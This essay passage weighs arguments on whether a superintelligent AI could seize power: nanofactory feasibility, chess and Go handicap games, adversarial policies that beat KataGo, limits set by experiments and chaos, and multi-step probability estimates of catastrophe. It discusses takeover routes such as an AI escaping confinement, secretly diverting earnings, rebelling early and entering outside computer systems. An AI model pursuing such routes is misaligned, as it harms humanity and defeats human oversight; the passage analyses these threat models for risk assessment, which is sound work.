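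Experimenters can find out how long Smalley's list is, and for a long time its length was close to zero. In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist, looked into the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had started in the early 2000s to build Drexler's machine out of diamond and similar carbon structures. They had hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all their papers were theoretical. In one simulation, a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five, though a later paper reported success every time. The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface, so it switched to silicon. As far as titotal could tell, nobody had placed even one pair of carbon atoms on diamond in this way. Titotal guessed that at the 2023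 rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years off, if they were possible at all. Believers had been far too optimistic before, including Yudkowsky, who guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

Three years later, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reported placing the carbon atoms, though on silicon. The researchers work for CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose team includes Freitas and Merkle. In a vacuum, at four degrees above absolute zero, they put single pairs of carbon atoms on chosen spots in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. They arranged nine pairs in an X. They also attached new pairs to pairs already in place, forming four-atom chains, and these harder steps worked 84 to 92 percent of the time.

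They used neither water nor enzymes, so Smalley was wrong to think that precise chemistry always needs them. But the list is still short, and the error rate is very high for a factory. If each step works 93 percent of the time, a nine-step pattern will come out perfect about half the time, and a hundred-step pattern less than once in a thousand attempts. Drexler predicted steps as reliable as the switches in a computer.

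Error rates can fall quickly, however. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon a similar tool produced the intended result only 40 to 60 percent of the time, so the researchers could rarely plan more than about five steps. After they replaced one atom in the tool's structure, it removed silicon atoms as intended in all 163 attempts, although a tool that failed almost 2 percent of the time could still have a run like that by luck. AI is also beginning to help with such work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules to build materials. An estimate that assumes the research rate of 2023 is therefore probably too long, although nobody can say by how much.

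### Could a microscopic machine do it?

All these experiments took place inside large machines that supplied the cold and the vacuum. bhauth (2023), in *grey goo is unlikely*, argues that a microscopic machine couldn't supply its own. Without liquid inside it, its parts would stick together. A vacuum would leak and take too much energy to maintain, and the chemicals needed to build diamond would destroy any enzymes nearby. Diamond is also so stable that a machine with a diamond shell couldn't take it apart to divide. If the machine needs enzymes anyway, bhauth adds, rigid arms are an extra system that living cells do without.

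These objections are strong against machines that live and multiply outdoors but much weaker against a factory on a desk, which could have an ordinary vacuum pump. One commenter suggested using biology to multiply and dry machines to make the things biology can't. A reply to bhauth proposed hybrids that would use whichever approach worked for each task. Others complained that bhauth fixes one problem at a time and then finds a new problem with the fix, while a good designer would change several things at once. Bhauth answers the question of what a superintelligence might find that chemists have missed by asking what if it finds a way to travel faster than light, or a unicorn that grants wishes. This comparison overstates the case, because faster-than-light travel conflicts with a basic law of physics, whereas several of bhauth's objections are only that something would take too much energy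 or that no known reaction would do it.

Yudkowsky also has a general reason to expect that engineers could improve on biology. He says that proteins fold up "like spaghetti held together by static cling", whereas covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold diamond together. titotal replies that covalent bonds run the whole length of a protein chain, that the folds are held mostly by weaker hydrogen bonds, and that some proteins have covalent links between the folds too. Yudkowsky answers that a structure fails at its weakest link, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He argues that evolution leaves such weak links in place because it can't make several coordinated changes at once. For example, it has rarely invented the freely rotating wheel, because a wheel and its bearing are each useless without the other.

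A protein engineer who read the exchange thought the static cling was factually wrong but a good analogy. An organic chemist was less impressed, explaining that a long enough strand of collagen will snap before you can pull it free, because the many weak bonds along its length add up to more than one strong bond. Comparing bonds one by one therefore exaggerates how weak biological materials are. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* added that ordinary diamond is harder than bone but also more brittle, which Yudkowsky said he hadn't expected. One physicist thought the best possible carbon composites would outperform biological materials by less than a factor of ten.

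Yudkowsky is right that materials stronger than flesh are possible, but this does little to show that a nanofactory could be built. His argument is about what the finished machines could do, while the difficulty is in making them. Strong bonds make this harder, because a machine that picks up atoms also has to release them. Enzymes release molecules easily because they hold them with weak forces. As one reader pointed out, a weapon also does not need to be as hard as diamond to get through human skin, since parasites already do it.

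### A week, with few trials

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes the main argument against building nanomachines as quickly as the story describes. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every component on it. Nanomachines have no tested components. We may know all the relevant laws of physics, but nobody can use them to calculate exactly what a large collection of atoms will do, so somebody has to build the parts and test them.

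Its readers had some good replies. Approximate methods already predict the behaviour of many molecules well, and an AI might improve them greatly. It could run the most demanding calculations only for a few basic building blocks and then treat those as known parts, much as chip designers do with transistors. Drexler has pointed out that people built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Engineers allow for what they don't know by making things stronger than necessary.

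How much this helps the AI depends on how often its predictions are right. If a design has 20 new parts and each has a 90 percent chance of working as predicted, the whole design has about a 12 percent chance of working the first time. At 99 percent per part, the chance is about 82 percent. A superintelligence might reach 99 percent for proteins, because people have collected so much data on them. It is harder to see how it would reach that for parts unlike anything anyone has made.

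The AI could fit many trials into a short schedule by running them side by side. If each design had an independent 1 percent chance of working, 500 different designs would give it a 99 percent chance of at least one success. But some trials have to follow one another, because the AI can't test a third-generation machine until it has a second-generation one to build it. If each round of ordering, assembling and measuring took a week, fifty rounds would take almost a year. Somebody would also have to measure the results. The story requires only one person willing to mix what arrives in the post, and that person couldn't tell the AI much about why a machine smaller than a bacterium had failed.

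An AI that wanted better information would need a proper laboratory. titotal writes that human laboratories work at a human pace, and that people would first have to build a fully automated one, probably over several years. A commenter who expected a million superintelligences by about 2030 thought the superintelligences might finish such a laboratory in less than a year if they had an obedient nation of human workers. The two disagreed less about the chemistry, and both were more than 90 percent confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is physically possible. The commenter gave around a 50 percent chance that we will see something like a very powerful nanofactory, but only 5 percent for one made of diamond-like material. titotal doubted that even a million superintelligences could invent the technology in a year with the resources available on Earth.

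Even if the commenter is right, an AI that commands a nation is no longer working in secret and already has most of the power the nanofactory was supposed to give it.

### If the story fails

Since every step has to work, a reader can multiply the chances. Suppose someone gives the AI a 95 percent chance of designing the proteins, 60 percent of building the first machine, 30 percent of moving to harder materials, and 5 percent of doing all of it within weeks, with each estimate assuming that the earlier steps succeed. The whole story then has just under a 1 percent chance, or about 17 percent without the deadline. Other people will choose other numbers, but the deadline will lower the total more than any other step unless they are very confident that the AI could manage with few trials.

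The harm to the risk case if the nanofactory story fails depends on which of the three roles the story plays. The harm is greatest where the story serves almost as a premise, in the claim that everyone would die without warning. Critics can weaken that claim by showing that building a nanofactory would take years of work that people could notice, even if nanofactories are possible.

An unconvincing story can put people off even when it is only an illustration. In *For FAI*, a materials scientist describes finding the leap from smart computers to nanobots so unconvincing that it would have been a reason to dismiss the whole subject without some earlier goodwill. titotal worries that mistakes about chemistry act as a "gullibility filter", driving away readers who know the science or check the facts and keeping those who don't. A movement that lost its chemists this way would also become worse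 at noticing its other mistakes.

The story is now weaker as an existence proof, but it hasn't been refuted. bhauth's objections, if they are right, show that one kind of machine can't exist. titotal's findings concern how hard people have found the work, which is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Neither claims to have disproved AI risk in general, and bhauth says that an AI might have other plausible ways to take over societies or kill most people. Still, Yudkowsky relied on the story to support his general claim about AI capability, so its weakness should make him less confident in that claim.

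Yudkowsky's alternative, in which an AI repurposes algae, avoids the step from proteins to diamond, so Smalley's dilemma and most of bhauth's objections don't apply to it. But it still requires trials. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* points out that if an AI built on existing life, the cells would still have to form a network, run complicated software and communicate with the AI. Nobody knows how to make cells do that, and finding out would probably take a long series of experiments too.

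## Does greater intelligence bring physical power?

The argument about trials is part of a wider disagreement. Yudkowsky expects a large enough advantage in intelligence to make up for a lack of laboratories, factories and allies. Many of his critics think an AI without those things would stay fairly weak, however well it reasoned. Chess and Go offer a small-scale test, since nobody can settle this by experimenting on a superintelligence. A strong program can start a game with a handicap, and the results show how large a handicap its skill can overcome.

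### Playing without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program whose developers have trained versions for games in which it starts with pieces missing. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that one of these versions started without a knight and still beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world's second-ranked player, 14–2 in fast online games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which Leela took on a bigger handicap, starting without a rook against strong club players and masters. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed at a rating of about 2321, high enough for a minor master's title. Many of the opponents were teenagers who were probably underrated. They had 90 minutes each and were playing for prize money, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games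 at once on a home computer. Every human winner played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some players with over 90 percent accuracy lost.

Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela, then tried a more extreme handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore it over 30 fast games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won 20–14.

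Skill can make up for a surprising amount of material, but less of it when people have time to think. In three-minute games without a rook, Leela performed at 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty. In Jerusalem, where people had an hour and a half, it performed about 600 points lower. By the rating formula, a change of 600 points shifts the odds by a factor of about 32. Kaufman's estimates imply that having an extra rook instead of an extra knight helps a person by only about 200 points in slow games. A grandmaster named Liang, who played with an extra knight, also did better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that he won none and lost six of his ten games at three minutes a side, but lost none of his other four games. People would have this kind of time in a takeover that unfolded over years, but not in one that took a week.

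The weaker side also does better when it leaves the stronger side fewer options. The humans who won in Jerusalem found ways to simplify into winning endgames. Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, did something similar in July 2026 against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and Shin began each game with two stones on the board, an advantage worth about 18 points. He lost the first of three games and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse said that Shin chose a long and difficult opening sequence in the second game that fills a whole corner of the board. KataGo calculated that the corner would be a hard fight for its opponent, but Shin had already learned the right answers from KataGo and memorised them.

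KataGo also played under restrictions. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), it had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. Another program, FineArt, wins about 90 percent of its faster games against professionals with the same two-stone advantage.

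None of this shows how large a disadvantage a superintelligence could overcome outside a game. Leela gives up a rook but keeps most of its pieces, and no amount of skill would let it win with only a king. The case for AI risk likewise depends heavily on what resources the AI has at the start. People will estimate these very differently depending on whether they imagine a program sealed in a laboratory or millions of copies running companies and writing their software.

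### A superhuman program with a simple weakness

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat the Go engine KataGo in 2023 without a handicap. He won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is therefore wrong to describe Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo.

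But a computer had found the method for him. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its defeats, and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. It learned to build a small group of stones, let KataGo surround them, and then surround KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo had many chances to save the ring but didn't react until it was too late. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' summary of the project, reports that the adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Extra calculation was not a reliable defence, because the adversary could win even when KataGo explored possible continuations up to ten million times before each move.

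A score of 97 percent would normally mean that the adversary was about 600 rating points stronger than KataGo. But *Human games* records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the adversary convincingly. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and any of those professionals would easily beat Wang. Ratings can't describe a circle like this, because they place every player on a single scale.

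The weakness has been hard to remove. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions based on the adversary's trick. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained the adversary further, it won up to 92 percent of its games with a slight variation on the same trick. They trained another adversary that won 91 percent of its games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. More calculation helped KataGo somewhat, but one adversary still won 56 percent of games against a 2024 version that searched very deeply.

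Tseng and colleagues then tried two repairs of their own. They ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving, and they built a Go program on a different type of neural network. Neither repair stopped the attacks. One new adversary beat the final defender in 81 percent of games, although it was trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. Human players can easily learn to see the danger in all these positions.

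KataGo's defeats show that an AI can get superhuman results and still have simple weaknesses. People might be able to exploit similar gaps in a much more general AI. But the researchers had an opponent that didn't change, access to its network and as many games as they wanted, and they could lose without consequence. A hostile AI would try to deny people these conditions, and one that could reason about its own defeats might notice the pattern after the first. People and their institutions also have simple weaknesses that an AI could look for, although it couldn't practise on an unchanging copy of a government.

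### Where human power comes from

In 2008, Yudkowsky relied on the comparison between humans and other animals, which assumes that humans dominate the planet because each of us is clever. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, doubts this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. The American isn't more intelligent but benefits from what other people have discovered, built and organised.

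It follows that an AI somewhat cleverer than any human would not automatically have better technology than humanity. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not make the remaining work quick. Grace also points out that clever people don't rule the world. People with an IQ of 130 earn only roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace answers the objection that humans are all too similar for such figures to mean much by noting that the best and worst chess players differ by about 2,000 rating points.

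This is a strong objection to stories in which one slightly superhuman AI invents a new weapon on its own. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of copies, which would amount to a society of their own. Grace also thinks AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and working together, so they might use our inheritance more fully than we do. We can also infer little about AIs from the figures on income, because clever people can't copy themselves and have to compete with other clever people under the same laws.

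Grace's point about permission is harder to answer. Much of a modern person's power comes from things other people allow, such as owning property, earning wages, voting and holding office. If an AI's earnings go to the company that owns it, the AI could do brilliant work for years without becoming any more powerful. To gain power, it would have to secretly take some of those earnings or persuade people to give it rights and positions. Its success would depend on how vigilant and willing people are, as well as on how intelligent it is.

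### Three barriers

Even with permission, an AI still has to turn good ideas into working technology. Nielsen describes three barriers that even a superintelligence would face. One is intellectual, because the right idea may be hard to find. For some problems, people can check a proposed answer quickly but know no way to find one without an enormous search, and a superintelligence might have trouble with those too. Another is resources, because some discoveries need expensive equipment. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in the 1960s, could use their intelligence to build better detectors, but they still needed a giant particle accelerator.

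The experimental barrier is the most disputed. Nielsen argues that even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that human cells store their instructions in DNA. That fact depends on how life happened to begin and evolve, so somebody has to discover it by observation. The same applies to climate, psychology and any other subject in which accidents of history matter.

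When people already have an accurate theory that covers the relevant details, thinking can produce a lot of new knowledge without new experiments. Nielsen gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages and was an important discovery implicit in existing ideas. In other cases, it is harder to tell whether thinking is enough. Physicists know the equation that governs the particles in water, but as far as Nielsen knows, they have not derived the ordinary laws of water flow from it. He expects a superintelligence to find many such consequences of known laws, but says he can't know how many.

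Different attack stories face different barriers. A program that looks for flaws in software faces mostly the intellectual barrier, since people wrote the software and a computer can test it immediately. Building a machine from unfamiliar materials involves all three barriers. Persuading a particular official depends on accidental facts about that person, but many of those facts are already in emails and public records, which an AI can read. The experimental barrier therefore matters most for facts that nobody has recorded.

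A simple formula shows how the barriers limit speed. If a project takes people A years of thinking and B years of experiments, and an AI thinks s times as fast and needs only 1/r as much time for experiments, it will take

T = A/s + B/r.

Suppose a ten-year project is half thinking and half experiments. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as people, like the one in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, would finish the thinking in under three minutes. If it needed the same experiments as people, the project would still take five years, and thinking even faster would hardly help. To finish in a week, the AI would have to cut the time spent on experiments by a factor of about 260, by choosing them better, doing without most of them or running many at once. Yudkowsky and those who emphasise experiments therefore disagree largely about how much an AI could cut that time.

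### Learning from a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued for a very large r in *That Alien Message* (2008). In this story, the average human IQ is 140, and astronomers notice stars flashing in a pattern. People work out that the flashes encode pictures sent by beings who are running our universe as a computer simulation. Those beings think so slowly that humanity has years to study each picture. People deduce the physics of the outside world from very few pictures and eventually outwit its inhabitants. This takes half a billion years inside the simulation, which is three days outside it.

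Yudkowsky argues that people use evidence wastefully. He says that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not yet prefer it to Newton's theory.

Information theory gives him some support. The answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of possibilities, so thirty answers can pick out one possibility from a billion. A single webcam picture contains millions of yes-or-no facts. People don't extract everything they could from what they see, and scientists have often had the evidence for a discovery long before anyone understood it.

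But the facts have to bear on the question. Three frames of a falling apple give three positions, from which an observer can calculate one acceleration. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory amount to less than one part in a billion, whereas a webcam with a thousand rows of pixels measures position to about one part in a thousand. The frames therefore don't contain the evidence to settle which theory is right, however intelligent the observer is. Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is consistent with this, because he says only that the AI would consider Einstein's theory. To build something, an AI would also need to know which theory was true.

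So the story is more persuasive about forming hypotheses than about testing them. An AI that could think of every plausible explanation would waste fewer experiments, since it could choose the ones that would rule out the most explanations. It might also find evidence in old data that people had overlooked, and it would have far more than three frames to work with. These advantages could make r large, but the story gives no reason to expect a particular value. The humans in the story also have half a billion years to think, and their opponents are slower and less intelligent than they are.

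### What nobody can predict

For some questions, no amount of data or thought would be enough. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting position grow so quickly that they soon change its whole behaviour. AI Impacts works through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve hits it has grown by a factor of

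5^12 ≈ 244 million,

which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. At that point nobody can say which way the ball will go next. Even if a player could somehow measure the ball's position a million times more precisely, that would add only eight or nine predictable bounces. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, AI Impacts adds that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, so this limit applies to every possible intelligence.

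*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies the idea to stories about AI. In one kind of story, an AI in a sealed box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This starts a chain of events that is too complicated for any human to follow and ends in disaster. Some features of human brains seem to be chaotic, so an AI probably couldn't plan such a chain, however intelligent it was.

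But few attack stories depend on predictions of this kind. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead but denies that such limits would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that a good planner would make plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. People can build roofs, for example, without forecasting next winter's storms.

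A planner can also watch what happens and make corrections. A skilled pinball player waits for the ball to come back and hits it again, rather than calculating twelve bounces in advance. This is a good way to deal with chaos, but an AI that had to rely on it would need lasting access to the world, and each new action would give people another chance to notice it. Chaos therefore counts most against plans that rely on a single subtle push, and very little against an AI that can keep adjusting.

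### Ideas and physical power in 2026

In 2026, AI made intellectual discoveries that surprised experts. One was about multiplying matrices, the square tables of numbers that computers multiply constantly. The usual method takes about n^3 operations for two tables with n rows. Mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37 over decades, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

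This supports both sides. An AI found, without experiments, a method that people had missed for decades in a closely studied field, as Yudkowsky's view of rich domains would lead us to expect. But the AI also proved that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, so even a superintelligence could not reach the exponent of 2 that many experts had hoped for. The practical gain is also modest. For tables with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 reduces the number of operations about fivefold, ignoring any extra overhead in the new method. A saving like this could let an AI do more with the chips it has, but wouldn't help it get more of them.

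Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, also from November, come closer to a weapon. Lattice systems are codes designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, along with results that support the security of some other lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two US standards it examined, though it expects the attack to improve. The AI had solved part of the intellectual problem, but anyone who wanted to use the attack would still need a powerful quantum computer.

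An AI can turn ideas into power most easily through computers, and in 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that models they were testing had entered real outside systems. An AI that could do this reliably and without being caught might obtain the money and computing power that Karnofsky's argument relies on. But control of a company's computers does not by itself give an AI control of its factories, at least while people can disconnect the machines or refuse strange instructions.

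Results in robotics are impressive, but less so than those in mathematics. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. At that rate, a robot that could not correct its own mistakes would complete twenty such steps in a row only about 44 percent of the time. General-purpose language models did worse. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had them control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In the same month, it became the first model to score 100 percent on a difficult test of abstract reasoning.

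This gap may not last, since robots have improved a lot in the past few years and AI can help design better ones. But an AI can be far ahead of people at mathematics while still behind them at handling objects, so its intellectual achievements are a poor measure of how close it is to self-sufficiency.

Evidence about r should come from laboratory work. AI can already carry out some delicate physical experiments. For example, a system at Oak Ridge moves single molecules. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments by comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude designed the experiments, a separate program ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude's experiments needed less than half as much computing power as those in the best human attempt on each problem, a ratio of 2.3. In the imaginary ten-year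 project, an r of 2.3 would reduce the five years of experiments to a little over two.

That is far below 260. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had been doubling about every three months, and at that rate it would pass 260 in less than two years. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue or whether it applies to chemistry and engineering. Experiments in AI research run on computers, so choosing better ones saves nearly all the time that bad ones would have wasted. In a laboratory, researchers who choose their experiments perfectly still have to wait for cells to grow, materials to arrive and equipment to be repaired.

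## How detail changes the probability of a catastrophe and people's estimates of it

Critics point out that a detailed attack story is unlikely to come true because it has many steps. Defenders answer that there are many possible stories and only one has to come true. Both are right, but someone who accepts both points can still arrive at almost any total probability. Obstacles that many stories share matter a great deal in this argument. For example, slow laboratory work would delay an AI trying to build a nanofactory, and it would delay many other schemes too.

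### Steps, routes and shared obstacles

Suppose a plan has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26.

A claim that needs every step to hold is called conjunctive. Now suppose an AI could try five quite different plans, each with a 10 percent chance of working, and that the success of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one works is

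1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41.

A claim is disjunctive if it needs only one of several routes to work. If five plans each have a 10 percent chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41 percent. If they all need the same invention, and that invention is the only difficulty, they will succeed or fail together, so the chance is still 10 percent.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time some shared obstacle blocks all five plans, and that otherwise each has a 20 percent chance. Each plan considered alone still has a 10 percent chance, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^5), or about 34 percent. Larger obstacles bring it down further:

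| Chance that a shared obstacle blocks all five routes | Chance of each route otherwise | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 80% | 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

If a person lists five routes and gives each a 10 percent chance, the total could still be anywhere from 10 to 41 percent. If an obstacle shared by all the routes blocks them half the time, even adding a hundred more routes that share it can't raise the total above 50 percent.

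Critics and defenders therefore disagree much more about the obstacles that the stories share than about the number of stories. Possible shared obstacles to human extinction include the need for self-sufficiency, the need for slow experiments, and the chance that people notice. A defender can weaken an obstacle by describing a route that avoids it. For example, Karnofsky's army of copies needs no new chemistry, so a proof that nanofactories are impossible would not rule it out.

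Nobody has good figures for how often such obstacles would stop AI. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability of catastrophe, or "P(doom)", can hide this. Its example is a die with a star on one side for certain and possibly on three others. A reasonable person might be only 1/6 confident that a star will come up, but would put the chance that one *could* come up at 4/6. Critics who ask for a worked mechanism are asking for evidence that would raise the lower number. The chess argument mostly supports the higher one, because it gives reasons not to rule a route out.

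### Alternatives at every step

Kaj Sotala agrees with critics that the usual takeover story has too many burdensome details. In that story, a research group builds an AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) replaces each part of this story with a list of alternatives.

An AI might not need to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe if it were good enough at manipulating people, attacking computers or waging biological warfare. It might not need to escape, because its makers could release it to make money, out of ethical conviction, or because they were dying and hoped it would save them. It could even remain officially confined to advising a company, if its advice had always been right and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. It might also act with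 only a small chance of winning if waiting could let a rival AI act first and make that chance even smaller.

Having more than one way to complete each step can raise the probability of a catastrophe considerably. If a story has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole story has about a 6 percent chance. If the AI has two independent ways to complete each step, each with a 50 percent chance of working, then each step has a 75 percent chance and the total rises to about 32 percent. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps in one story can easily overlook these alternatives.

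Sotala's summary lists two levels of power an AI might gain, nine sources of its abilities, nine ways for it to gain autonomy, and the choice between one AI and several. These allow 324 combinations, though some would make little sense. The combinations are far from independent, because nearly all of them need an AI that works against human interests and people who fail to stop it in time. But having alternatives does get around some obstacles. For example, proof that no AI could break out of a sealed computer would rule out escape, but six of the nine ways to gain autonomy involve people releasing the AI.

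Some of the extra probability comes from counting less severe outcomes. Sotala includes AIs that gain a "Major Strategic Advantage", meaning enough power to threaten a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. In one of his scenarios, many weak AIs rebel early to avoid being overtaken by other AIs, and they do terrible damage before people contain them. People would still be in charge afterwards. Sotala argues that the turmoil could make a later and worse failure more likely, but a route to ten million deaths still shouldn't count in full towards the probability of extinction.

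### When survival is the unlikely story

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, reverses the critics' argument, because he thinks survival is the outcome that requires too many steps. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) gives AI ruin a probability of more than 90 percent within our lifetimes and lists about sixteen things that have to go right to avoid it. For example, a leading organisation has to know a way of using AI that would prevent the world's destruction and have enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and their staff must not leak the technology.

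If the sixteen problems were independent and humanity had an 86 percent chance of solving each, it would have only about a 9 percent chance of solving them all. But Soares admits that they aren't independent. A world competent enough to solve one would probably do well at others, and a very good technical solution might make some of them unnecessary to solve. He accepts that, however long the list of problems, the chance of survival is at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

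The length of the list supports Soares's case much less than it seems to, because most of the 90 percent comes from a single judgement about competence. His main evidence for that judgement is the American government's response to COVID-19, when federal agencies obstructed private testing and seized protective equipment that states had bought. One reader complained that Soares mostly states his beliefs and gives few mechanisms or opposing considerations, so others can judge the items only by how plausible they sound. The same reader thought the Department of Defense would be more likely to handle dangerous AI, and that the government had acted competently in blocking exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The pandemic response is relevant evidence, but it is a small sample of what governments do.

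A commenter on Soares's post noticed that he assumes a hostile AI would defeat us but doesn't list this capability premise. If the AI might lose, people could fail at several of the sixteen tasks and still survive. A 91 percent chance of at least one failure, combined with a 50 percent chance that the AI would then win, gives about a 46 percent chance of catastrophe. A reply defended the missing premise with the usual arguments for the general capability claim. Soares needs that claim to conclude that failure would lead to catastrophe, however many ways to fail he lists.

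### Multiplying the premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the capability premise explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 by giving a probability to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true. In simplified form, they are:

1. Developers will be able to build and afford AIs that make plans, understand their situation and outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring power: 65 percent.
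2. They will have strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. It will be much harder to build such AIs without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that people still want to use: 40 percent.
4. Some of the flawed AIs will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
5. This will grow until humanity permanently loses power: 40 percent.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

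The product is about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Attack stories bear mainly on the fifth premise. If a story somehow convinced Carlsmith that AIs that got that far were certain to win, his original total would rise from 5 percent to about 13 percent. If critics persuaded him that such AIs had only a 10 percent chance of winning, it would fall to about 1.3 percent. To lower his estimate for the fifth premise that far, critics would have to find an obstacle to nearly every route AIs could take, because the premise doesn't depend on nanotechnology or any other particular weapon.

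Yudkowsky distrusts estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, and he gives an example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four stages. Silver's original figures implied a 25 percent chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

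Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages tend to make three mistakes. They estimate the later stages from what they believe now, instead of supposing that the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also prefer to assign moderate probabilities, so they can make any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low estimate will be tempted to list more stages.

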